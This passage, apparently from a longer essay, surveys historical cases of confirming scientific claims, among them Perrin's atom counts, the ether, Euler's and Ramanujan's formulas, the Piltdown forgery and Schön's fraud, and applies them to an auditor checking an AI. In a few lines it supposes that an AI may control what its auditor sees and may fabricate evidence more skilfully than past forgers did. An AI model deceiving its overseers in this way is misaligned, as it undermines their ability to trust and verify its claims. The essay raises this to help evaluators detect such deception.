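3. By the theory, the heavier the particle, the shorter this distance, in exact proportion. A grain must therefore weigh about 200 million times as much as an air molecule, after allowing for the buoyancy of the water.
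4. Perrin knew what a grain weighed from its size and density, so he could calculate the weight of a molecule.
5. A mole of air weighs 29 grams. Dividing this by the weight of one molecule gives about 7 × 10²³ molecules.

His second method used Brownian motion, the restless wandering of small grains in a liquid. In 1905 Einstein had worked out how far a grain should wander if molecules were constantly hitting it. His formula can be rearranged to give Avogadro's number, N:

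N = RTt / (3πaζx²)

Here R is the gas constant, T the temperature, t the time, a the radius of the grain, ζ the viscosity of the liquid and x² the average squared distance the grain moves in one direction. In water, a grain one micrometre wide should move about 5 micrometres in half a minute, but only 10 micrometres in two minutes. In the first tests, Victor Henri's measurements disagreed with the formula, but Perrin's student Chaudesaigues found excellent agreement in 1908, according to the editorial notes in the Einstein Papers. Perrin and his team later varied the size of the grains 70,000-fold and the viscosity 125-fold, and got values for Avogadro's number between 55 × 10²² and 72 × 10²².

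Other physicists could count atoms almost one by one. A gram of radium emits about 34 billion helium atoms a second, and each makes a flash on a screen or a jump in an electrical meter. That adds up to about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ atoms a year, which form 39 cubic millimetres of gas. A mole of gas fills 22.4 million cubic millimetres, so it must contain about 62 × 10²² atoms.

Perrin's book of 1913 listed thirteen values, including these:

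| What researchers measured | Avogadro's number (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Grains at different heights | 68.3 |
| Wandering of grains | 68.8 |
| Rotation of grains | 65 |
| Light scattered by a fluid near its critical point | 75 |
| Blueness of the sky | 60 (with a question mark) |
| Light from hot bodies | 64 |
| Helium from radium | 64 |

The modern value is 60.2, so Perrin's own three measurements, on wandering, rotating and settling resin grains, were 8% to 14% too high. Each depended on knowing the size of the grains, so an error in measuring size could have affected all three. The estimates from the blue of the sky and from the helium that radium produces did not depend on grain size.

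### What Perrin's agreement supports

Wesley Salmon saw Perrin's work as an argument to a common cause. The experiments had so little else in common that their agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence unless they all depended on the same molecules. Stathis Psillos put the argument in Bayesian form. The agreement would be very improbable if molecules did not exist. Their existence was also not very improbable beforehand, because researchers had ruled out other causes of Brownian motion, such as vibrations from traffic and currents in the liquid.

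The philosopher van Fraassen (2008) argues in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* that this account misrepresents what was at stake. The leading rivals of atomism also relied on things nobody could observe, such as special forms of energy. Scientists demanded that each side provide ways to measure the quantities in its theory, and that different ways of measuring a quantity agree. Perrin did this for atomism, but his experiments measured Avogadro's number only if one already accepted much of the theory, including the assumption that a resin grain behaves like a giant molecule. On van Fraassen's view, Perrin showed that atomism was the right direction for physics but did not independently prove that atoms exist.

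He cites Perrin's own remark that Avogadro's number can be eliminated from any two of the equations. This leaves a relation between things people can observe, such as Brownian motion and the decay of radium. A sceptic could accept all these relations and say nothing about molecules. Perrin replied that without molecules nobody would have found the relations. This is true, but it concerns how scientists found the equations, and a false theory can also lead people to true equations.

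Van Fraassen is right that every measurement assumed some theory, but the measurements did not all assume the same parts of it, and he grants that they could have disagreed. If matter were continuous, there would be no reason for the helium calculation and the resin grains to give numbers within a factor of a thousand of each other, let alone within 15%. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence for molecules.

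Robert Hudson argues that Perrin trusted one method, counting grains at different heights, and used it to check the others rather than reasoning from their agreement. More generally, Hudson argues that if one method is more reliable than the others, a scientist should use it and ignore the rest.

A review of Hudson's *Seeing Things* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a medical counterexample. If one small randomised trial found that a drug reduced deaths by 2%, and ten large studies of a less reliable kind found that it increased them by 1%, a doctor would be wrong to ignore the ten studies. Perrin's own table is another reason for doubt. The method he supposedly trusted most gave 68.3, and eight of the other twelve values were closer to the modern figure.

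Scientists at the time seem to have found the agreement among the results convincing. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent of atoms, had accepted them by 1909. Coko argues in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* that the evidence was persuasive because the results were numerical, were close together and relied on different theories, and because researchers could eventually explain the results that did not fit. Perrin said in his Nobel lecture (*Jean Baptiste Perrin*, Nobel Prize) that a growing probability had finally become certainty.

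Accepting atoms meant different things to different people. Henri Poincaré, who had long treated theories as useful conventions, accepted the atom in 1912. But Ivanova (2013), in *Did Perrin’s Experiments Convert Poincare to Scientific Realism?*, argues that this did not make him a realist about scientific theories.

Chen and Hricko draw a more modest conclusion than Salmon's, but one that still includes the existence of atoms. Perrin showed that matter contains separate particles by counting how many there are in a given amount. He did not confirm the rest of his theory about them. He pictured molecules as hard, elastic balls, and his book described the atoms of each element as identical and indivisible. Physicists have since found that many elements have atoms of different weights and that atoms can be split, but the estimate of the number of particles in a mole has hardly changed.

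### The wave theory of light

The history of light is less reassuring, because supporters of the wave theory considered the mistaken part of it essential. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the French Academy of Sciences with a theory of light as waves. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who preferred the particle theory, worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc, which seemed absurd. The centre of the shadow is the same distance from every point on the disc's edge, so waves from all round the edge would arrive in step and reinforce each other. François Arago, another judge, did the experiment and found the spot.

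Poisson, an opponent of Fresnel's theory, had chosen this test because he expected the theory to fail it. He knew of no other reason to expect the spot, so its appearance should have counted heavily in Fresnel's favour. Philosophers still tell the story for this reason, but John Worrall has argued that the judges made little of the spot and were more impressed by how accurately the theory fitted known patterns of light.

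The particle and wave theories could both explain why light bends when it enters water, but they required different speeds. In the particle theory, light bends because the water pulls it in and speeds it up by a factor of about 1.33, while in the wave theory it bends because it slows down by the same factor. In 1850 Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Most physicists had already adopted the wave theory by then, but the remaining supporters of the particle theory found his result hard to explain away.

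Sound waves need a medium such as air, and physicists assumed that light waves needed one too, which they called the ether. It had to fill all of space and be stiff enough to carry very fast vibrations, yet let the planets through without slowing them down. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether and found a much smaller one than they expected. In 1905 Einstein published a theory in which the ether was unnecessary, and in the same year he proposed that light also comes in discrete packets. Physicists still use waves to calculate the bright spot, but they no longer believe in the ether that Fresnel thought carried them.

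### Whether success shows truth

A natural argument is that theories which predict surprising facts must be at least roughly true, because otherwise their success would be a miracle. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan replied with a list of theories that he considered successful in their time but that scientists now reject. The list includes the ether, phlogiston, caloric (a fluid people once identified with heat), the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy and the four humours of medicine. He said he could extend it almost indefinitely.

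The theories on the list varied greatly in their success. Doctors could fit the four humours to almost any illness after the fact, but nobody used them to predict anything like Poisson's spot. The list is much shorter without the theories that mostly accommodated known facts, but the ether and caloric remain, since physicists used both to make correct and precise predictions.

The usual reply is that a successful prediction confirms only the parts of a theory that the prediction depends on. Pierre-Simon Laplace's correction to the speed of sound is a good example. Newton's formula gives about 280 metres per second in air at 0°C, but the true speed is about 331. Laplace realised that a sound wave warms the air as it squeezes it. The warming makes the air springier and raises the calculated speed by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, to about 331. Laplace thought that squeezing air released caloric,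 a fluid that he believed heat consisted of. But his calculation depends only on air warming when it is squeezed quickly, whatever heat is.

The same reply works for light. To derive Poisson's spot, one adds up contributions that depend on the distance from each point at the edge of the disc, without specifying what is vibrating. On this view, the spot confirmed that light behaves like a wave but did not confirm the ether, just as the alloy sample's survival confirmed that the alloy would not crack but left open whether inspections could stop.

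The objection is that people can tell which parts were needed only after some of them have turned out to be false. Alai defends the reply but admits this. He gives the example of predicting that any swan in the Italian town of Urbino will be white. A person may derive this from "all swans are white", which is false because Australia has black swans, when "all Italian swans are white" would have been enough. Before anyone had seen a black swan, there was no obvious reason to prefer the weaker claim. In 1818 physicists could not conceive of a wave without a medium, so the ether would have seemed necessary for the prediction.

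Alai concludes that a surprising success shows that a theory is at least partly true, but not which part. How much that helps depends on what the theory is used for. Fresnel's theory was safe for designing lenses, but Michelson and Morley used it to predict the size of an effect that depended on the ether, and they did not find that effect. An engineer with a successful AI theory of her alloy can remove one assumption at a time and check whether the confirmed predictions still follow. If they do, the tests have not supported that assumption. If they don't, the assumption may still be false, because a weaker one that nobody has thought of might yield the same predictions.

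Peter Vickers has proposed a different way to recognise claims that will last. At least 95% of the relevant experts in a large and varied scientific community must consider the claim an established fact. According to Vickers, no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. Alai doubts that the standard guarantees more than partial truth, because he thinks scientists have agreed very widely on claims that were far from completely true. The standard would also be hard to apply to a claim that only an AI can assess, because there would be no community of human experts to ask, and a thousand copies of one model would not be a varied community.

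### Which cases people remember

Evidence from a different subject or a new instrument settled each of the disputes, and more of the same evidence would not have. Further observations of Venus's phases could not have decided between Copernicus's system and Tycho's, and more data on chemical proportions could not have established that atoms exist. The decisive evidence usually came late. The discovery of aberration followed Copernicus's book by 185 years, Perrin's experiments followed Dalton's theory by a century, and Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit followed Le Verrier's work on it by 56 years. Astronomers found Neptune less than a month after Le Verrier's final prediction, but only because they could check it directly with a good telescope.

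People who waited for such evidence were not necessarily more careful. An astronomer who refused to believe that the Earth moves until 1838 would have been wrong for more than a century after there was good evidence for it. But a physicist who believed in the ether in 1880 agreed with nearly all the experts. An auditor who must decide this year, like an astronomer in 1610 or 1860, lacks the later discoveries that make the right answer look obvious.

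Drawing a general rule from cases this famous is also risky. Coko complains that philosophers use history to illustrate views they already hold. Different philosophers have presented Perrin's work as an inference to the best explanation, an argument to a common cause, a severe test, Bayesian reasoning and calibration. When so many accounts can fit one episode, fitting it is weak evidence for any of them.

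Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often agreement between different kinds of evidence misleads people. Most educated people have heard of atoms, but few have heard of mesosomes, which biologists once took for a real structure in bacterial cells and now think were produced by the way they prepared samples for the microscope. Many more such mistakes may be remembered only within a small field. Laudan's list has the opposite fault, since he chose only theories that failed. A fair test would take a random sample of the claims that scientists of, say, 1850 thought well supported by several kinds of evidence, and find out how many have survived. Until somebody does this, an auditor can learn from the history of science how such claims succeed and fail, but not how often.

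## Claims from gifted or dishonest people whom others could not check

An AI often controls what its auditor sees, unlike Le Verrier, who could not control what other astronomers saw when they looked for his planets. Some people have also had this kind of control. A few understood their subject far better than anyone who had to judge their claims, and others faked the evidence.

### Euler's unproved step

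In the late seventeenth century the Swiss mathematician Jacques Bernoulli tried to find the exact value of this endless sum:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 + …

Each term is 1 divided by a square number. Bernoulli failed to find the sum, and wrote that he would be much obliged to anyone who succeeded. Adding the terms one by one is a very slow way to approach the answer, since the total is still about 0.001 too small after a thousand terms. Leonhard Euler, a pupil of Bernoulli's brother, found a quicker way to approximate the sum and got 1.644934. In the 1730s he found an exact value, but only by taking a step he could not justify.

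He began with a fact about polynomials, which are sums of finitely many powers of x. The roots of a polynomial are the values of x that make it zero. If a polynomial equals 1 when x is 0 and has the roots r₁, r₂ and so on, then it equals (1 − x/r₁)(1 − x/r₂)…, with one factor for each root. Euler applied this to the sine:

1. The sine of x, divided by x, equals the endless series 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …
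2. It is zero when x is π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on.
3. Euler treated the series as a polynomial with infinitely many roots. The factors for π and −π multiply to give 1 − x²/π², the next pair gives 1 − x²/4π², and so on.
4. When one multiplies all these factors together, the x² term is −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) times x². In the original series it is −1/6 times x².
5. The two must be equal, so the sum is π²/6.

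The third step is the unproved one, because the rule for polynomials can fail for an infinite series. For example, multiplying (sin x)/x by e^(x²) changes neither its roots nor its value at 0, but the x² term becomes 5x²/6. Euler's argument would then give a sum of positive numbers the value −5π²/6, or about −8.2.

Euler knew that the step was daring, and his friends raised objections. He tested its consequences instead. The value of π²/6 is 1.644934, which agreed with his earlier approximation to the last digit. Comparing the x⁴ terms gave π⁴/90 for the sum of 1 divided by each fourth power, and this agreed with a numerical calculation too. He then applied the same method to 1 − sin x and obtained

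1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4

which Leibniz had already found by other means.

The mathematician George Pólya argued that Euler had good reason to trust his result before he proved it, and that he reasoned as a scientist does. Each verified consequence made the conjecture more credible, and so did the success of closely related conjectures. Euler seems to have given more weight to exact agreement, as with Leibniz's series, than to agreement in the decimals. But he kept doubting, calculated more decimals and tried more series. About ten years after the discovery, he published a different proof, which mathematicians accepted.

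A wrong formula would match six decimal places by luck only about once in a million times. The match would mean little if Euler had tried a million combinations of π and other numbers until one fitted the value he already knew, but his derivation left him nothing to adjust. It also gave the right answer for other series. His tests were good evidence for the sums he checked and for his treatment of the sine, but not for the third step as a general rule. That rule is false, and mathematicians did not work out when the step is valid until the nineteenth century.

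### Ramanujan's letters

In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras who earned £20 a year and had no university education. The letter contained pages of formulas without proofs. According to IMSc, a mathematics institute in Chennai, Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood went through them that evening and concluded before midnight that the writer was a genius and not a fraud.

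Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, describes his reactions to fifteen typical formulas from the letters. He recognised a few, including one of Laplace's and one from a 1907 paper by the mathematician L. J. Rogers. Two concerned integrals, on which he was an expert, and he managed to prove them with more trouble than he had expected. Several sums of series were harder than they looked, and he suspected that Ramanujan had more general theorems that he was keeping to himself. Three formulas about continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction, defeated him completely. One of them was:

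1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e^(2π/5)

It is hard to see why the two sides of the equation should be related, and harder to prove that they are equal. But anyone with a calculator can work out both, and each comes to 0.998136.

Hardy decided that these three had to be true because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He also considered whether the writer might be dishonest, but rejected this because "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill".

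This argument relies on starting odds, since Hardy thought that both explanations of the letter were rare and that fraud was the rarer one. An auditor can't apply it to an AI, because a system may be extremely skilled and also trained in a way that rewarded it for being believed. Hardy also gave this account with hindsight, in 1936. By then mathematicians had verified thirteen of the fifteen formulas, including the three that had defeated him.

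The other two were flawed. One gave a good approximation, but Ramanujan had wrongly claimed that rounding it to the nearest whole number always gave the exact answer. (Investigating this mistake led him and Hardy to some of their best joint work.) The other was literally true but suggested more accuracy than it had.

Hardy estimated that about two thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India repeated what European mathematicians had already found. A rediscovery is evidence of ability only if the person has not read the original, and leakage causes the same difficulty with AI forecasts. The library in Madras had a book containing a famous series for counting primes that Ramanujan said he had found himself. Hardy believed him, partly because the chapter with the series also explained a point that Ramanujan got wrong. Hardy found it incredible that Ramanujan could have read the chapter and still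 made the error.

### A formula for the primes

Hardy's 1921 obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan*, includes Ramanujan's second letter to him, in which Ramanujan in effect asked Hardy to judge methods he could not follow by checking their results. Ramanujan admitted that his methods made 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equal to −1/12, and expected Hardy to direct him to a lunatic asylum. He asked Hardy to verify his results and, if they were right, to grant that "there may be some truths in my fundamental basis".

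Hardy would have been wrong to do this for prime numbers. Ramanujan claimed to have a formula for the number of primes below x whose error would stay small however large x became. He said that up to 100 million it usually gave the exact number and was sometimes off by 1 or 2. In support, he quoted values for x = 50, 300 and 1,000, where the formula was within 0.2 of the true count.

Hardy compared the formula with much larger counts. He also listed the errors of a simpler approximation, the logarithmic integral li(x). About one number in log t is prime near a large number t, where log is the natural logarithm, so li(x) adds up 1/log t over all values of t up to x.

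| x | Primes below x | Error of li(x) | Error of Ramanujan's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 216,816 | +155 | 0 |
| 10 million | 664,579 | +339 | +88 |
| 100 million | 5,761,455 | +755 | +97 |

Ramanujan's formula was off by 97 in 5.8 million, which is less than 0.002%, and Hardy was not surprised that it had misled Ramanujan. But Ramanujan had claimed an error of 1 or 2, and anyone with a table of primes up to ten million could have refuted that. The claim that the error always stays small is also false.

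Bernhard Riemann discovered in 1859 that the irregularities in the primes depend on the complex zeros of a function called the zeta function. Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes. Ramanujan's theory left the waves out, as if the zeta function had no complex zeros. Berndt (1994), in *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers*, agrees that this assumption caused some of the errors and that Ramanujan generally overestimated the accuracy of his formulas. Hardy later examined Ramanujan's attempted proof of the prime number theorem, which describes roughly how common primes are. The theorem is true, but Ramanujan had derived it from two false statements.

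In April 1913 Ramanujan replied to Hardy that he did not agree that the formula was wrong, and that any terms he had left out would be very small (Ramanujan, 1913, *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy*). He recognised the mistake later, after he had learned the established theory.

Hardy's rule that nobody could have invented such formulas unless they were true would have failed for Ramanujan's claims about primes, since he did have the imagination to invent false ones. He worked largely by generalising from numerical examples. This worked very well for formulas like the continued fraction, where a mistake would usually show up in the first few decimals. With primes, he could work out only small cases, which fit his formulas much better than large ones do.

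### Every computed value pointed the wrong way

In Hardy's table, li(x) is always greater than the number of primes up to x. Carl Friedrich Gauss found the same for every value up to 3,000,000 and conjectured that it was always so, according to *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014). Nobody has computed an exception. *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x)−li(x)* (2025) reports that computations have confirmed the pattern for all x up to 10¹⁹.

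Littlewood nevertheless proved in 1914 that the number of primes up to x overtakes li(x) and falls behind it again infinitely often. His proof gave no idea where it first overtakes. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that this must happen before 10^(10^(10^34)). Hardy thought this the largest number that had ever served a definite purpose in mathematics. The number of primes is now known to overtake li(x) near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, but it may do so earlier, at possible places from about 10¹⁷⁶ onwards.

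The reason it takes so long is that two effects compete. On average li(x) is too large by about √x / log x. Riemann's waves push the number of primes above and below this average, and they usually partly cancel. Littlewood proved that they sometimes line up well enough to put the number of primes ahead of li(x) by at least

K × √x × log log log x / log x

where K is a fixed positive number. The triple logarithm grows without limit, but extraordinarily slowly. It is about 1.33 when x is 10¹⁹ and only about 1.89 when x is 10³¹⁶.

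The values up to 10¹⁹ are excellent evidence about numbers of that size but weak evidence that the pattern always holds. If the first exception is near 10³¹⁶, the conjecture still passes every test that anyone has run, so the likelihood ratio between "always true" and "first fails near 10³¹⁶" is 1. The tested numbers are also all small, so they are not a random sample of all numbers, and testing more small numbers would not fix that.

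Euler had far fewer numerical results, but each was harder to get by luck because many digits had to agree, whereas the conjecture about primes predicted only which of two numbers would be larger. When an AI supports a mathematical claim with a billion worked examples, an auditor should ask a mathematician how large a counterexample would probably be.

### The second site at Piltdown

Euler and Ramanujan believed what they claimed, but at Piltdown, a village in southern England, somebody manufactured the evidence. In 1912 Charles Dawson, a solicitor who collected antiquities, and Arthur Smith Woodward, head of geology at the Natural History Museum in London, announced that they had found a fossil link between apes and humans. It had a human-like skull and an ape-like jaw with two worn molars. Primitive stone tools and animal fossils from the same gravel were the same reddish-brown colour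 and suggested that the find was very old. Over the next two years, diggers also found a canine tooth intermediate in size between an ape's and a human's, and a carved bone shaped like a cricket bat.

This looked like agreement between several kinds of evidence, but some anatomists doubted that the skull and jaw belonged together. Gerrit Miller of the Smithsonian Institution argued that the jaw came from a chimpanzee, and William King Gregory of the American Museum of Natural History agreed. They thought the remains of a human and an ape had ended up in the same gravel by chance.

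In 1915 Dawson wrote to Smith Woodward that he had found a second site about 3 kilometres away, with two more pieces of human-like skull and an ape-like molar. Human and ape remains could believably have mixed by chance at one site, but not at two. *Farewell to Piltdown* notes that people who believed the remains came from a single creature took the new find as confirmation. The find also won over some doubters, according to *New genetic and morphological evidence suggests a single hoaxer created ‘Piltdown man’* (De Groote, Girdland Flink and colleagues, 2016).

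The best-known convert was Henry Fairfield Osborn, the head of Gregory's museum. Textbook History's *Henry Fairfield Osborn and Piltdown Man* recounts that he cited Miller's argument in a 1916 book but became a prominent supporter after he saw the specimens in 1921. He remarked that the pieces from the second site were exactly the ones he would have chosen to confirm the first find. The new fossil also suited his theory of human evolution, which was under attack. Scientific American's *Piltdown Man and the Dualist Contention* adds that Gregory eventually changed his mind, perhaps because so many others had.

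The doubters reasoned soundly about accident, but a second site could not rule out forgery. Suppose an anatomist in 1914 put the chance of a single creature at 60%, of an accidental mixture at 39% and of a forgery at 1%, and thought a matching second site a hundred times less likely if the first had been an accident. The second site would then raise his confidence in the creature to 98%. It would also make forgery more than twice as likely as accident, because a forger could plant a second site, making the find as likely under forgery as under a real creature. The engineer met the same limit with claims designed to pass her tests.

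There was little reason to treat the two sites as independent. Weiner, Le Gros Clark and colleagues (1955) later pointed out in *Further Contributions to the Solution of the Piltdown Problem* that only Dawson had reported the second site and nobody had recorded exactly where it was. Nobody found anything more after he died in 1916. The museum generally kept the original bones locked away, so most anatomists studied plaster casts and could not tell whether somebody had stained the bone or filed the teeth.

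### How chemists exposed the forgery

Buried bones slowly absorb fluorine from groundwater. The rate varies by place, but older bones from the same site generally contain more, as Linda Hall Library's *Kenneth Oakley* explains. Oakley, a geologist at the museum, tested the Piltdown bones in 1949 and found that neither the skull nor the jaw was as old as people had thought.

The result seemed to support the view that the jaw and skull came from a single creature. It showed that the jaw was no older than the skull, which counted against the theory that an ancient ape had become mixed with a more recent human. But this inference relied on the auxiliary assumption that all the bones were genuine fossils. Weiner, Oakley and Le Gros Clark (1953) explain in *The Solution of the Piltdown Problem* that the test was also too imprecise to distinguish a fossil from a modern bone when the sample was very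 small.

Joseph Weiner, an anatomist at Oxford, then suggested that the jaw was a modern ape's and that somebody had altered it. He filed and stained a chimpanzee's teeth and got something that looked remarkably like the Piltdown molars. Once the three researchers were looking for a forgery, they found signs of it almost everywhere:

- **Fluorine.** With a better method, the skull contained 0.1% and the jaw less than 0.03%, no more than a modern bone might.
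- **Nitrogen.** Bones lose nitrogen as their protein decays. Fresh bone contained 4.1%, the jaw 3.9% and the skull pieces from the first site an average of 1.4%.
- **Wear.** The two molars in the jaw had flat surfaces that sloped at different angles, which is hard to explain by chewing. The canine was heavily worn although it had barely finished growing, and under a microscope it had fine scratches like those left by an abrasive.
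- **Colour.** The skull was stained brown all the way through, but the jaw mainly at the surface. The canine had a coat of something like paint, with pure white tooth beneath it.

The researchers also considered an innocent explanation for the nitrogen, that somebody had soaked the specimens in a gelatinous preservative. If so, the porous skull bone would have absorbed more of it than the dense teeth, but the teeth contained more nitrogen.

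Dawson openly admitted that he had dipped the first pieces of skull in a chemical containing chromium, believing it would harden them. The skull pieces that the team dug up later in 1912 contained no chromium, as expected. The jaw also came out of the ground later, in Smith Woodward's presence, but it did contain chromium. The most likely explanation is that somebody had stained it to match the skull before burying it.

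Weiner and colleagues concluded that the molar from the second site almost certainly came from the first site's jaw, and that one of the skull pieces from the second site probably came from the first site's skull. In 2016 De Groote and colleagues found matching DNA in the canine from the first site and the molar from the second. Together with the shapes of the teeth, this made it highly likely that all the ape material came from a single orang-utan. The forger had stained and filled the pieces from both sites in the same way. De Groote and colleagues think the forger was Dawson, though they are uncertain whether he acted alone.

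The forger could hardly have prepared for a precise fluorine test in 1912, because Oakley, who was the first to use the method successfully, did so only later. But anatomists already had microscopes, and they could have seen the angles of the teeth with the naked eye. They missed the forgery for forty years partly because few of them could examine the originals, and partly because those who doubted the fossil were mostly arguing about whether it was an accident.

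### The same noise twice

Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, averaged about one paper every eight days between 1998 and the summer of 2001. He reported plastics that conducted electricity without resistance and transistors made from a single layer of molecules. Other laboratories tried to reproduce his most striking results and failed. These failures were weak evidence against him, because even if his results were real, another laboratory could reproduce them only if it could make devices as good as his.

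In 2002 some of Jan Hendrik Schön's colleagues noticed that graphs in two papers about slightly different materials looked very similar, and told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* reports that when one curve was laid over the other, the noise at both ends matched, down to each supposedly random wiggle.

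Two good experiments on similar materials may well produce similar curves, but their noise should differ. Suppose each graph has 20 wiggles, and each wiggle is equally likely to go up or down. All 20 will go the same way in two unrelated graphs about once in a million times, but they will always do so if somebody copied one graph from the other. The likelihood ratio in favour of copying is therefore about a million, and it would be higher if the heights matched too.

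Managers at Bell Labs had heard of problems with Schön's work the previous autumn but put them down to sloppiness, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*. A single duplicated graph could be a mistake, if someone attached the wrong file. After the news about the noise, the company appointed a committee of five experts, only one of whom worked at Bell Labs. They examined 24 allegations about 25 papers, looking for reused data, results too precise to be real, and results that contradicted known physics. They found misconduct in 16 cases.

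The committee investigating Schön could not settle the matter by repeating his measurements. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, found that he had deleted almost all of his original data files and that no working devices remained. The committee's chairman later told the American Physical Society that Schön admitted substituting data when the committee questioned him about it. Bell Labs fired him, and the committee cleared all of his co-authors, as Durrani (2002) reported in *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*. His many co-authors had not provided many independent checks, because they had largely relied on Schön's own data.

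### Who controlled the evidence

These cases differ most in whether other people could get new evidence without going through the person who made the claim:

| Claim | Who chose the evidence | Could others test something new? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's sum | Euler | Yes, by adding terms or trying other series | A later proof |
| Ramanujan's formulas | Ramanujan | Yes, by calculating both sides | Proofs, many by other people |
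| Ramanujan's count of primes | Ramanujan, from small numbers | Yes, with tables of primes | Larger counts and existing theory |
| li(x) is always larger | Nobody, but people could compute only small cases | Not for the numbers that mattered | Littlewood's proof |
| Piltdown | The forger | Only with access to the original bones | Chemistry and a close look at the teeth |
| Schön's devices | Schön | Only by building similar devices | A comparison of the noise |

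Euler and Ramanujan chose which results to announce, but this did little harm because anyone could check other results. Hardy could test Ramanujan's prime formula in ways Ramanujan had never tried, and it failed. The people who judged the Piltdown fossils and Schön's experiments mostly had to work with casts of the bones and graphs of the data.

The tests that exposed the two frauds checked how the evidence had been produced, not what the claims predicted. A missing link between apes and humans implies nothing about the chromium in a jaw, and a theory of transistors implies nothing about which way each random wiggle in a graph should go. Neither forger seems to have expected these tests. By the time anyone thought of them, the bones were in a museum and the graphs were in print, so the forgers could no longer change the evidence. An auditor who keeps an AI's original data can likewise apply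 tests devised after the claim is fixed.

But the engineer should not expect an AI to make the same mistakes. Schön could have given each graph fresh noise with a few lines of code, and a forger who had read about Piltdown would start with an old jaw. Forgers who avoided such mistakes may never have been caught, so the known cases probably make forgery look easier to detect than it is. The engineer would be safer if she chose where to cut a sample of the alloy itself and sent it to a laboratory with no connection to the AI.

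That would not protect her from a mistake like Gauss's. He had nobody to suspect and could check any number he had time to calculate, but his conjecture fails only for numbers far too large for him to check.
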